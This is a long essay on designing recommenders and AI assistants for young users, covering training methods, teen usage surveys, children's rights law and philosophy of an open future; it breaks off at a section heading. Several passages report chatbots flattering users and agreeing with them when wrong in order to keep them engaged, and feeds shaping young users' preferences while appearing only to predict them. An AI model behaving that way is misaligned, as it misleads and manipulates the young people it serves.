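# Designing AI systems for users whose preferences are still forming

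## Young users and the systems that learn from them

Recommenders and assistants are AI systems that adapt to their users. A recommender selects and ranks items, such as videos, songs or posts, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each one. An assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out requests. The companies that build these systems learn what users want mostly by watching what they click, what they ask for and which answers they approve.

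Systems that learn from their users work best when those users already know what they want, which children and adolescents often do not. Their tastes, values and self-control are still developing, partly in response to what they see on screens. Designers, parents and lawmakers therefore have to decide how much weight to give a young person's current wishes when these may conflict with what that person needs to grow up well.

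### How a recommender learns

A video service may hold millions of clips and has room to show a few at a time. It usually chooses them in four steps. The software first cuts the catalogue down to some hundreds of candidates, using the user's own history and the histories of people who watched similar things. A statistical model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely the user is to respond in various ways. Next, the software combines those estimates into one score and sorts the clips by it. A simple version of the score looks like this:

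score = w₁ × P(finishes the clip) + w₂ × P(likes it) + w₃ × P(shares it) − w₄ × P(skips it)

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that the company sets. Finally, the service records what the user did, and the company updates the model with those records to make its next predictions more accurate.

The weights a recommender gives to different signals matter most, because they define what counts as a good recommendation. Engagement optimisation means choosing outputs to increase measured use, such as clicks, watch time or return visits. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) describes large recommenders as using likes, shares and watch time as stand-ins for value and optimising for them. A company could give weight to other signals, such as users' answers when asked whether a clip was worth their time, but few people answer surveys, while every user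 produces watch time.

The records also cover only users' responses to what the service has shown them. If a user has never seen a guitar lesson in the feed, the model has no direct evidence of how that user would respond to one and has to estimate the response from other people's behaviour.

### How an assistant learns

Developers build an assistant in stages. They first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. They then train it further on examples of requests and good replies, so that it follows instructions. After that come ratings. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a number r. In the standard method, the numbers have to fit this rule:

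P(a rater prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should split evenly between them. If one answer scores higher by 2, about 88% of raters should prefer it. The developers then adjust the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers. Many developers also use AI models as raters, guided by written principles, and collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

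A rater normally judges one answer or one short conversation at a time. A rater comparing a finished essay with a set of hints for writing one can say which better meets the request, but cannot see what a pupil would have learned from each by the end of the school year.

A recommender builds a detailed record of each user and makes predictions from it. An assistant is trained beforehand, largely on other people's judgements, and each user then steers it through requests and, on some services, through stored notes from earlier chats. In both cases, the company treats behaviour such as a swipe, a request or a rating as evidence of what a user wants.

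A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system built or used to act as a friend, partner or confidant. The definition includes use because, as Neugnot-Cerioli points out, a general chatbot can become a companion in private even if nobody designed it as one.

### How many teenagers use them, and for what

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot. The fullest breakdown by age comes from a March 2026 survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), published by Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group on children and media, reports that the share who had used a chatbot rose from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17. A second survey by the same organisation asked about AI use in free time. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 77% of teenagers in that survey had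 used AI and 47% did so at least once a week.

Schoolwork is the most common use of AI in the middle teens. Among 13- to 15-year-olds who use AI of any kind, Common Sense Media found that 91% had used it for schoolwork, 84% for fun and 77% to make things such as images or stories. Sixty percent had asked about their health or body, and 54% about decisions on their future. A quarter of all 13- to 15-year-olds would ask a chatbot for homework help before asking any person.

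The Pew Research Center found somewhat lower figures than Common Sense Media when it surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). It found that 64% used chatbots, 57% had used them to search for information and 54% had used them for help with schoolwork. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Part of the difference arises because Pew's percentages for each use refer to all teenagers, while Common Sense Media's refer only to those who use AI. The pattern looks similar outside the United States. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry* draws on a survey of nearly 3,000 teenagers in the US, Brazil and France, and learning was the main use in all three countries.

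Emotional use is much harder to measure. Two more surveys covered it directly. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the results of a survey of people aged 12 to 21 by the research organisation RAND. *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), from the US suicide-prevention charity The Jed Foundation, reports on a survey of more than 5,500 middle and high school students. The estimates range from 12% to more than half.

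| Survey | Who answered | What counted as emotional use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US teenagers aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| HealthDay, on RAND's survey | US, aged 12–21, results published June 2026 | Using a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | US AI users aged 13–15, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 39% |
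| The Jed Foundation | US middle and high school students, October 2025 to April 2026 | Using AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |

Question wording probably explains much of the spread in estimates. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 17-year-old says she has a chatbot help her put her tasks in order when she has too many. She uses AI when overwhelmed, but she might not call that emotional support. The samples also differ. The students in the highest estimate came from 21 schools and districts that had enrolled with the charity, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They may not resemble American students in general.

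RAND's figures are the most useful for judging the trend because its researchers measured the same thing a year earlier and got 13.1%. Most children would still turn to a person first. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 56% said they would first take a personal problem to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend, and 5% to a chatbot.

The best-known figure on companion chatbots comes from an older report, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which reported that nearly three-quarters of US teenagers had tried one and that half used them regularly. Education Week (2025) reported that some respondents may have counted ordinary chatbots as companions, which would inflate the numbers. In a Pew survey summarised in Ben's Bites' *A survey of 1,458 US teens*, 9% of US teenagers used Character.AI, one of the best-known services for talking to invented characters. The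 true level of companion use lies somewhere between these figures, and much of it may happen on general assistants. Roughly a third of the American and Brazilian teenagers in the Digital Wellness Lab's survey often used chatbots to role-play, express feelings or socialise.

US teenagers spend an average of at least 2.8 hours a day on social media (Survey Center on American Life, 2026), and recommender systems choose much of what they see there.

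### An example: the guitar, the feed and the essay

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 14-year-old has been given a guitar and means to practise for half an hour every evening, but most evenings she doesn't. One day after school she opens a video feed. She watches two clips of famous guitarists to the end, swipes past a lesson on changing chords, and then watches comedy until dinner. Later she does her history homework with an AI assistant. She asks it to write her opening paragraph, likes the result and gives it a thumbs-up.

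The video service has recorded that the user finished two guitar performances, skipped a lesson and watched a lot of comedy. The assistant's developer has her request for a paragraph and her positive rating of the response. Unless she typed it somewhere, neither company has a record that she meant to practise. From these records, the companies could conclude that she likes watching the guitar, dislikes learning it and wants her paragraphs written for her.

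Some of that may be right, but use is weak evidence even of enjoyment. Of the teenagers who had used AI, only 11% told the Youth AI Safety Institute that they enjoy it "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the survey. The institute suggests that teenagers may see AI as a tool, like a word processor, which nobody expects to love, or that they may feel ambivalent about using it at all. Both attitudes would produce the same usage log.

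Three terms help to describe her situation. A present wish is what a user asks for, chooses or says they want now. Her plan to practise and her swipe past the lesson are both present wishes, so her present wishes already conflict with each other, regardless of what any adult thinks. A developing interest is what a young person needs in order to become an adult who can form and pursue their own aims. Hers probably includes learning to build an argument and to keep at something difficult. It does not include becoming a guitarist, even though her parents would like that. Still-forming preferences are those that are absent, weak or unstable because the person is still developing, and experience will help to settle them.

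### Three ways a preference can be unsettled

A young user may not yet have a preference. A 14-year-old who has never heard flamenco, for example, has no opinion of it. A recommender still predicts the probability that she will like a flamenco clip, because it does so for every clip, but that number does not measure an existing taste, since she cannot have one until she has heard some flamenco.

A young user's preferences may also be unstable. At breakfast she wants to practise, at five o'clock she wants comedy, and both wishes are sincere. Adults do this too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a review of research on how preferences change, reports that people commonly plan to wait for the better outcome while both options are far off, then switch to the immediate reward as it comes close. It also separates preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals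 to identity and values. A feed that relies on swipes and watch time mostly collects evidence of momentary wants. Adolescents may be more strongly drawn to immediate rewards and approval than adults are, which would make the problem worse for them.

The last possibility is that a preference depends on what the person is shown. Suppose two 14-year-olds start out alike, but one gets a feed full of lessons and amateur players while the other gets polished performances. A year later, one may want to play and the other to watch, and each would report her preference honestly. Asking them more carefully would not reveal which preference was there all along, because neither existed at the start. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which choosing changed what people later preferred, most often when their first preferences were weak or uncertain. If that holds for feeds, a recommender could change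 a young user's preferences while appearing only to predict them better.

A user who has no preference yet needs a chance to try things. A user whose wishes swing from hour to hour may need help keeping to a plan. When a user's preference depends on the feed, the designer cannot decide what to show by asking what the user prefers, because the answer will partly reflect what the designer has already shown.

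### What still-forming preferences are not

An adult who sells her guitar and takes up running has replaced one settled preference with another, and she can compare the two against a life she knows fairly well. For a recommender, this is mainly a problem of delay, which giving more weight to recent behaviour will fix. The same fix does little for a 14-year-old who moves from guitar to comedy and back again. The recommender would follow her changes more quickly, but without showing which interest she will care about. The difference is one of degree, since adults also have weak preferences about things that are new to them, but a 14-year-old usually has fewer settled aims to judge a new taste by.

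Addiction is different again, because an addicted person keeps doing something despite the harm it does, and often despite a firm wish to stop. Their considered preference may be clear even though their behaviour departs from it. A 14-year-old who watches comedy until dinner may have no considered view about how to spend her afternoons. She may also develop a compulsive habit, but long hours in a feed are not enough to show that she has.

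Missing information is the easiest problem to fix. If a young user skipped a guitar lesson because she thought it cost money, telling her that it is free would change her choice. But to find out whether she will love playing the guitar, she has to play it for a while.

Whether a preference is distorted or still forming affects what others may justifiably do. Kanwal and Tran note that public health bodies treat preferences around smoking and drug use as fair targets for intervention, because misinformation, addiction and people's surroundings have shaped them. That reasoning assumes a distorted preference that someone ought to correct. If a preference is still forming, there may be nothing to correct yet, so anyone who wants to override a teenager's choice needs another justification.

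### Four answers

There are four main answers to how the feed and the assistant should treat the 14-year-old, and many people hold some mixture of them:

- Follow the young user's wishes: the systems should give her what she asks for and chooses, because it is her life and people learn to choose by choosing.
- Protect the future adult: the systems should sometimes hold back what she wants now, where providing it would cost her abilities or opportunities that she will need later.
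- Let parents decide: the adults who know her and are responsible for her should settle what the systems may show her and do for her.
- Set a minimum age: the law should keep her off some of these services altogether until she is old enough for her choices to stand.

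## The case for following young people's present wishes

People who hold this view think that anyone who wants to override a young user's wishes, whether a parent, a company or a government, has to show a good reason. Sometimes the reason is obvious, as when a 12-year-old asks an assistant to help him buy drugs.

### Why a young person's wishes should count

Young people know things about their own lives that nobody else does. A 14-year-old knows which friends she trusts, what she is afraid to ask at home and whether anyone nearby shares her interests. Adults can get even basic facts wrong. Savanta's *Children's wellbeing online* (2026) surveyed more than 9,000 people aged 10 to 21 and over 5,000 parents for the UK government. Young people reported spending just over four hours a day on social media, while parents guessed about two and a half. Some of the gap may come from the young adults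 in the sample. Young people in rural areas, or from small faith or cultural groups, also described social media as their main way to reach people like themselves. A parent with plenty of friends nearby could easily miss that need.

A young person's knowledge of her own experience gives her more authority on some questions than on others. She can tell better than any adult whether a group chat makes her feel less alone, but she has no special knowledge of how spending four hours a day in it will affect her by age 25.

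Young people also need practice making their own choices. John Stuart Mill compared judgement to a muscle in *On Liberty* (1859), and the comparison suits children well, although he excluded them from his principle of liberty. A teenager who spends a whole weekend on a game and regrets it learns something she would not have learned if her screen had been locked. She can learn this way only if she can see what she gave up and can recover from the choice. A feed makes it hard to see what she gave up, because she never experiences the afternoon she would otherwise have had.

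The philosophers Samantha Brennan and Anca Gheaus object to treating childhood only as preparation for adult life. If preparation were its only value, the childhood of someone who died at 12 would have been worth nothing, which few people believe. In "The Goods of Childhood and Children's Rights" (2014), Brennan lists things that make a childhood go well regardless of what they lead to, such as unstructured play, friendships with other children and time outdoors. Gheaus argues in "Unfinished Adults and Defective Children" (2015) that children have some valuable abilities to a higher degree than adults. She also thinks it is valuable in itself to spend part of life without a settled self, experimenting until one forms. If she is right, still-forming preferences are more than a defect for designers to work around, and a 14-year-old who drops the guitar for comedy and later comes back to it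 is doing something worthwhile.

This is a strong argument for giving weight to a child's present life, but a weaker one for following her present wishes. Time outdoors is on Brennan's list, but a teenager may prefer to stay in with her phone. A parent could send her outside for the sake of her present life, without appealing to her future.

Another reason to follow young people's present wishes is that the party overriding them would often be a company, which earns money from use and wants to avoid lawsuits. If an assistant refuses to discuss contraception with a 15-year-old, she cannot tell whether the refusal protects her or protects the company from complaints. The company also has to find out which users are children, and the Digital Rights Foundation's *Oversight Board Comment Submission* (2026) points out that age checks frequently require identity documents or biometric data. But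 a company that gives young users whatever they click on is also serving its own interests. This argument is therefore a reason to distrust companies' judgement both when they override young users' wishes and when they follow them. It has much less force against a parent, who has no product to sell.

### Children's rights law

The view has a legal counterpart in the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), a treaty that every UN member except the United States has ratified. It covers people under 18. Four articles matter most here:

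- **Article 5:** Parents have the right and duty to guide a child in using these rights, "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child".
- **Article 12:** A child who can form views has the right to express them on all matters affecting the child, and adults must give them "due weight" according to age and maturity.
- **Article 13:** A child may seek and receive information of all kinds, through any medium the child chooses. Governments may restrict this only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, health or morals.
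- **Article 17:** Governments must ensure that children can get information from a diversity of sources, and should encourage guidelines that protect them from harmful material.

Evolving capacities is the principle that a child's say should grow with their abilities. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied it to digital services in *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* (2021), after consulting 709 children in 28 countries. The committee notes that competence and understanding develop unevenly across skills and activities. A 14-year-old may judge news stories well but struggle to stop playing a game at midnight, so one age limit for everything fits her poorly.

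The committee also wants governments to ensure that recommenders do not put paid content with a commercial or political motive ahead of children's choices. It says filters should block harmful material without otherwise limiting what children can find out. It also wants governments to ban the profiling of children for commercial purposes. Read broadly, that ban would cover much of how an advertising-funded feed works. The committee wants guidance for parents to encourage balancing protection with children's growing autonomy, rather than prohibition or control.

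Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard but not the final decision, and Article 3 makes their best interests "a primary consideration". The UK government heard from more than 14,000 children in its 2026 consultation and then announced that it would ban social media for under-16s. Only 29% of the young people in Savanta's main survey supported a full ban. When the UK's technology ministry presented the plan, it cited the two-thirds of young people who agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms (DSIT, 2026). It is hard to say whether the government gave the children's views due weight, because the treaty does not define how much is due.

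### The Gillick test

English law has a more exact test of when a young person's decision should stand. The House of Lords set it in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). Government guidance from 1980 allowed doctors, in exceptional cases, to prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. The Court of Appeal agreed with her, but the House of Lords ruled against her by three votes to two.

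Lord Scarman, one of the majority, held that parents' right to decide on medical treatment ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to "understand fully what is proposed". His test was demanding, since a girl asking for contraception had to understand the moral and family questions, the emotional impact of pregnancy and its termination, and the health risks of sex at her age. He refused to fix an age because growing up is continuous, and he accepted that this would leave the law somewhat uncertain.

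Lord Fraser agreed that parental control is a "dwindling right", a phrase he took from an earlier judge. He allowed a doctor to go ahead without the parents if satisfied on five points:

1. The girl would understand the advice.
2. The doctor could not persuade her to tell her parents, or to let the doctor tell them.
3. She was very likely to have sex with or without contraception.
4. Her physical or mental health was likely to suffer without the advice or treatment.
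5. Her best interests required the doctor to act without her parents' consent.

Scarman's test is closer to the view that young people's wishes should decide, because it depends on the girl's understanding. Under Fraser's conditions, the doctor must also judge that what she wants is good for her. Later courts have both extended and limited the ruling. The High Court (2006) applied it to confidential advice on sexual matters, but added that parents are the best judges of a young person's welfare in the overwhelming majority of cases. In *Re W* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that a court could override a 16-year-old's refusal of treatment, so a minor's consent carries more legal weight than a refusal.

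The test transfers only partly to AI. Scarman was willing to trust doctors because they belonged to a highly trained profession with a strict ethical code and faced severe penalties for abusing their power. AI companies have no comparable professional discipline, and an assistant can learn little from a few typed lines about whether a user is competent. A recommender may make hundreds of selections for a user in a day, and nobody could check her understanding of each one. Scarman's idea that competence depends on the decision is more useful to designers. A 13-year-old may well be competent to choose her own music but not to let a company keep years of her private conversations.

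### A private question

Suppose a 15-year-old girl thinks she may be attracted to other girls. Her parents are devout and have forbidden her to read about homosexuality or other religions. She asks an AI assistant whether her feelings are normal and whether people who leave her faith stay close to their families.

On this view, the assistant should answer her accurately and should not tell her parents. She knows better than anyone what trouble she would face for asking at home. Reading an answer commits her to much less than medical treatment does. If a 15-year-old can be competent to consent to contraception, it is hard to argue that she cannot be competent to read about it. The Convention also gives her rights to privacy and to freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

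The UN committee supports much of this case. It calls for confidential access to trustworthy health information, and warns that monitoring software can stop a child from reaching a helpline or searching for sensitive information. It also says that privacy from parents may be vital when the parents are a threat, and that children should not need parental consent to use online counselling.

Her parents have a serious reply, since Article 14 of the Convention gives them a right to direct her in matters of religion, within the limits of her evolving capacities. They could add that a commercial product should not come between them and their daughter.

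That reply is a stronger objection to persuasion than to giving information. If the assistant explains what different traditions teach and tells her about a confidential helpline, she still decides for herself. If it congratulates her on leaving her faith, or agrees with whatever she leans towards that evening, it is helping to form her beliefs. This is a realistic worry. In NIHR's *AI Youth Council*, members of a British youth council on AI in healthcare said that people may take embarrassing health questions to chatbots because they do not feel judged, and that chatbots will agree with users who are wrong to make them feel better.

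A recommender could also go wrong by filling her feed with similar videos after she watches one by someone who left her church. She wanted an answer to one question, not a hundred videos about losing her faith. Respecting her wish means answering the question without building a profile of her religious doubts. If a nine-year-old asked the same thing, the principle of evolving capacities would support a shorter and simpler answer, with more encouragement to talk to an adult she trusts.

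### Choices made inside a product built to hold attention

Critics of this view object that the choices people make inside a product built to hold their attention are poor evidence of what they want. Many young people would agree. At the events Savanta ran alongside its survey, many said they used social media more than they wanted to, and several had tried app timers but found them too easy to override. *I love it, but I hate it* (Hollis and Jupp Kina, 2026) reports on research in which 49 young people across the UK, aged 14 to 24, interviewed and talked with one another. One interviewee said that social media now "freaks me out", then added that he sits on TikTok a lot.

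Supporters can accept this objection and still argue that the company should change the product and let the young person keep the choice. If autoplay makes an afternoon's viewing poor evidence of what a girl wants, the company can remove autoplay, and her later choices will be better evidence. If adults take the choice away instead, the product stays the same, and she will encounter it again when she is old enough to choose for herself. The objection also applies to adults who use the same feeds, yet few people conclude that someone else should choose for those adults.

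This reply works well for features such as autoplay and public like counts, which a company can remove without deciding what a child ought to want. It works less well for ranking, because some clip has to come first and no order is neutral. It is weakest where young people do not recognise harm when it happens. Hollis and Jupp Kina's participants said that when they were younger they had accepted distressing content as part of everyday life, and only later realised that it had hurt them. Even a feed that responded to every complaint would have missed this, because they saw nothing to complain about at the time.

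The case for following young people's wishes is stronger when they state those wishes after some thought than when a system infers them from clicks.

### What young people ask for

Young people mostly say they want more control over these systems. The more than 200 people aged 10 to 18 who attended Savanta's events wanted to keep messaging, news, revision material and communities built around shared interests. They also wanted companies to fix or remove infinite scrolling, autoplay and public like counts, and to explain how feeds choose what to show. In the main survey, 76% agreed that restricting certain features would make social media safer for children, and 84% supported daily limits, overnight limits or both. Young people at the events wanted these limits built into the platforms because they thought self-control was not enough. The health education programme LifeLab found a similar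 pattern in its own survey, where 81% of respondents supported restrictions on features and 46% supported a minimum age for signing up.

Their requests about AI are more varied. The young people at Savanta's events most consistently asked for compulsory labels on AI-generated content. One group proposed a government-backed health chatbot that would use only sources approved by the National Health Service, since young people already ask AI about their health. In Australia, Poulsen (2026) ran workshops on mental health chatbots with 32 young people, and one main theme was "humanising AI without dehumanising care".

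Canadian participants focused on how chatbots talk. *Gen(Z)AI*, by Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, describes a youth assembly that brought together 100 people aged 17 to 23 in four cities. Those at the Toronto meeting agreed that chatbots need regulation. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Forum Report* lists emotional dependence and letting chatbots think for them among their chief worries. According to the radio station CKOM, they also argued that many chatbots flatter users to keep them engaged. Global News reported that the assembly wanted users to be able to set how responsive and conversational a chatbot is.

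Many of young people's present wishes are for limits. If a teenager asks for a feed that stops at ten o'clock, a company that builds one is following her present wish, even if she wants to keep scrolling at five past ten. Following young people's wishes therefore conflicts with protecting them less often than it appears to from usage records.

However, many of the people asking for limits are older than those who would live under them. In Savanta's survey, 83% of those aged 16 to 21 supported minimum ages for AI chatbots, which would mostly affect younger children. Hollis and Jupp Kina's older participants likewise wanted to spare younger people what they had been through. Both groups have recent experience that parents lack, which makes their advice valuable, but a 12-year-old may want something different. At Savanta's events, the younger children cared more about likes and follower counts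 than the older teenagers did, and said they had little control over what the algorithm showed them.

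## The case for protecting the adult a child will become

A 20-year-old may wish that someone had limited her feed when she was 12. She could not have made that complaint at the time, when she may have wanted more of the feed. On the protective view, her interests as a 20-year-old already counted then, and adults were responsible for looking after them until she could do so herself.

### Rights held in trust

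The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave this view its best-known form in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). He sorted rights by who holds them. Adults and children share some, such as the right not to be assaulted, and only adults hold others, such as the right to vote. Children have a right to food, shelter and care because they depend on adults for them. Feinberg was most interested in what he called rights-in-trust. These resemble adult rights to choose, for instance, a religion or a job, but adults have to save them for the child until she can use them. A child's right to an open future means that adults should keep her important choices available until she can make them as an adult.

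Someone can violate a right of this kind years before the child could use it. Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby. Anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate, in advance, its right to walk down a public pavement. The bioethicist Dena Davis makes the same point about sterilising a child.

In both examples an adult does the damage, but Feinberg thought a child's own choices could also close off her future. In a passage quoted in *Re-defining an Open Future* (Murdoch, 2014), he wrote that respect for a child's future autonomy "often requires preventing his free choice now". *The child's right to an open future* (Darby, 2013) applies this to a boy who asks for a large tattoo or a vasectomy. His parents may refuse because he might regret a step he cannot reverse. But they may not impose the tattoo on him, because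 that would also take the decision away from the adult he will be.

When a boy gets a tattoo, it makes more sense to say that the adults involved violated his rights than that he violated them himself. If a ten-year-old asks for her whole inheritance in cash and the trustee hands it over, the trustee is the one who has done wrong. In the same way, a company that gives a teenager what she asks for may wrong the adult she will become, even though she asked sincerely.

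Even Feinberg accepted that other interests can sometimes outweigh those of the future adult. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, although state law required attendance until 16. Feinberg objected to an education that prepares a child for only one way of life, because a pious farmer's son would find it hard to become an engineer or a doctor. Yet he accepted the ruling because he thought two more years of school would make little difference to the children but might determine whether the sect survived. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, replies that missing those two years could end a teenager's chance of college, since few who leave then may ever go back.

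That disagreement matters for feeds and assistants because they rarely close off an option in one step, though a nude photograph that spreads online is an exception. Watching comedy for an afternoon doesn't close off any options, and neither does having an assistant write one essay. But Millum notes that some skills are very hard to acquire unless people learn them in childhood, so several years of either habit might. The argument for an open future is strongest against single, permanent steps, and its strength against gradual losses depends on evidence about how much young people lose and whether they can make it up later.

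### Whether a child's will is fully her own

Adults also make permanent choices they later regret, and other people mostly let them. If a 30-year-old may get a large tattoo, defenders of the protective view need to explain why a 14-year-old may not. Many adults choose badly too, so bad judgment alone does not explain the difference.

The philosopher Tamar Schapiro gives a different answer in *What is a child?* (1999), which asks what could justify treating someone as if her choices were "not quite her own to make". According to PLATO's *What is a child*, a summary from an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, Schapiro compares childhood to Immanuel Kant's state of nature, a condition without a common political authority. People there can hold land, but nobody has the standing to settle who rightfully owns it. Similarly, a child has desires and acts on them, but has not yet formed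 the settled principles that would decide between them. Children work towards such principles partly by trying out different characters in play.

She sharpened the argument in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003) by separating the claim that children make bad choices from the claim, often confused with it, that they cannot yet make choices, good or bad, that are fully their own. Only the second, she argues, could persuade someone who thinks adults have a right to make their own mistakes. She compares the child to a friend who suddenly wants to quit a job she loves during a severe depression. You might drive her somewhere else that morning to keep her from quitting, because the decision comes more from the illness than from her. Children's choices are likewise not fully their own, because children have not yet become themselves.

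Schapiro's account fits the 14-year-old with the guitar quite well. She may have no settled view about whether her wish at breakfast to practise should govern her wish at five o'clock for comedy, so a company that follows the later wish cannot defend itself by saying it respects her decision, and an adult who prefers the earlier wish cannot simply claim to be enforcing her will either.

Schapiro argues that when a child cannot yet govern herself, rule by adults is better than rule by her impulses only if adults make it so. They have to protect her interests and help her become able to govern herself. As far as possible, they should also explain their decisions with principles she could one day adopt. An app that locks at ten o'clock without explanation might protect a teenager's sleep and still fall short of this standard.

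The account suits young children better than adolescents. One of Schapiro's examples is a father who overrules his two-year-old's choice of pyjamas on a cold night. A 14-year-old who has kept to a plan for months, and can defend it against her parents, seems to have made that plan her own. In 1999 Schapiro suggested that children gain authority over their lives one area at a time. She now holds instead that adults have authority over children as a class and should use a child's competence to decide which freedoms to give her. In practice, designers still face the question in *Gillick* of whether a particular young person understands a particular decision.

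### Why adults cannot keep every option open

Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with as many open options as possible. Mills (2003), in *The Child's Right to an Open Future?*, questions whether that is possible or even desirable. Each skill a child learns takes time from another. A teenager who spends her two free hours a day on the guitar may become good enough to study music, but she will not also become a competitive swimmer. If she divides those hours among ten activities, she may have no serious option in any of them.

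Millum shows how strange the demand becomes when taken literally. In one of his examples, a sect admits only people baptised as infants, and its leader offers to baptise a man's baby daughter for free. The father refuses, which closes an option she would have had as an adult. In another, a mother takes a better job in a city where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Few people would say either parent has violated their child's rights.

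Millum also thinks Feinberg's argument is logically flawed. Feinberg infers that because others may not make certain choices for an autonomous adult, they may not make those choices for her while she is a child. But respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A baby has made no decision to respect. Millum adds that Feinberg's example of amputating a baby's legs is misleading, because the amputation would violate the baby's present right to bodily integrity even if the baby were never going to walk.

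Most philosophers who use Feinberg's idea have therefore adopted a weaker version of it. Lotz (2006), in *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, defends a duty to provide a range of feasible and valuable options, along with the skills to choose among them. Millum finds this sensible but points out that the right itself doesn't determine which options matter, so someone still has to decide. In a later article, *No right to an open future*, Millum argues that any justified claims made in the name of this right can rest on children's interests or on other, less disputed rights. If he is right, designers can't rely on the phrase "open future" to justify a restriction and have to name the interest it protects, but most of their obligations remain.

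### How upbringing shapes the adult who will judge it

A young user's upbringing will shape what she is glad of at 30, so a designer can't easily use that to decide what she needs. Of the two 14-year-olds with different guitar feeds, the one who became a player may be grateful for the lessons, and the one who became a listener may be grateful for the performances. Their gratitude doesn't show which feed a designer should have chosen.

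Feinberg put this problem as a paradox. A person needs a self to determine her own life, but she cannot have made that self on her own, because she would have needed an earlier self to make it, and so on without end. He replied that the paradox depends on two exaggerations. No child is wholly unformed, since even a baby has a temperament, and nobody needs to be fully formed before starting to shape her own life. A child contributes a little at first and more each year. On this view, parents should respect her early leanings but may still teach her their own values.

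This reply explains how people can become self-determining at all, but it gives less help in deciding which influences to allow. As Millum observes, parents who follow a child's natural leanings too closely would leave a lazy child lazy and a shy child shy. Most people would also blame parents who didn't try to shape their child's morals. In *Featured Philosop-her*, the philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan describes the liberal dilemma of childrearing: shaping children's values is central to raising them, yet imposing values on other people usually seems wrong. A recommender makes Feinberg's advice even harder to follow, because by the time a girl is 14, her visible leanings may partly reflect what it has shown her.

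In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) discusses a related puzzle about adults. If someone's new values follow from her old ones, she has not really changed, but if they do not, it is hard to see how the change was her own doing. Callard argues that a person can work towards a value she does not yet fully hold, and that this value explains her efforts. A beginner may practise scales for the sake of a love of music she expects to understand only later. This gives designers a reason to take seriously the 14-year-old's plan to practise, even though she seldom keeps to it. The plan may be an early attempt to become someone with new values, which her viewing history would not reveal.

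### Weighing past, present and future selves

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, raises a further problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences change what people care about and also teach them what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way. Her main example is having a first child. In *Choosing the self we want to be*, she describes this as an irreversible choice that changes the person who makes it. Would-be parents cannot use their present values to predict how much they will value parenthood, because parenthood may replace those values.

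Growing up involves many such experiences, including falling in love and losing a faith. Paul's argument weakens a teenager's claim to know what she will want, but it also weakens an adult's prediction for her. Her parents know how adolescence changed them, but that doesn't tell them how it will change her. The argument also gives designers a reason not to hold her to what she wanted at 14. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw this lesson for personal assistants, arguing that tying people to their current values may keep them from experiences that often change values.

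Richard Pettigrew asks how someone should choose when her values will change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that she should give weight to her past, present and future selves and combine their values. With only two selves, the calculation for each option looks like this:

total = (1 − w) × present self's score + w × future self's score

Here w is the weight that the future self gets, between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that a service can fill the 14-year-old's guitar feed with performances or with lessons:

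| Feed | Her score now | Score from the adult she becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly performances | 8 | 7, as a listener |
| Mostly lessons | 4 | 9, as a player |

If both selves count equally, performances score 7.5 and lessons 6.5. If the future self gets 80% of the weight, lessons score 8 and performances 7.2. The answer changes when the future self's weight passes two-thirds, and nobody knows how to set that weight. The scores are also hard to compare, because a listener and a player would judge a good life by different standards.

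A more serious problem arises if the company can influence the future self. Suppose that years of performances leave her so easily pleased by the feed that the adult listener gives it a 10. Performances then score highest at every value of w. A designer who counted only the satisfaction of future selves would have a reason to produce easily satisfied adults. Pettigrew's method is meant for people making their own decisions, and it becomes much more dangerous when a company uses it on someone whose tastes the company helps form.

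### Abilities that almost any life needs

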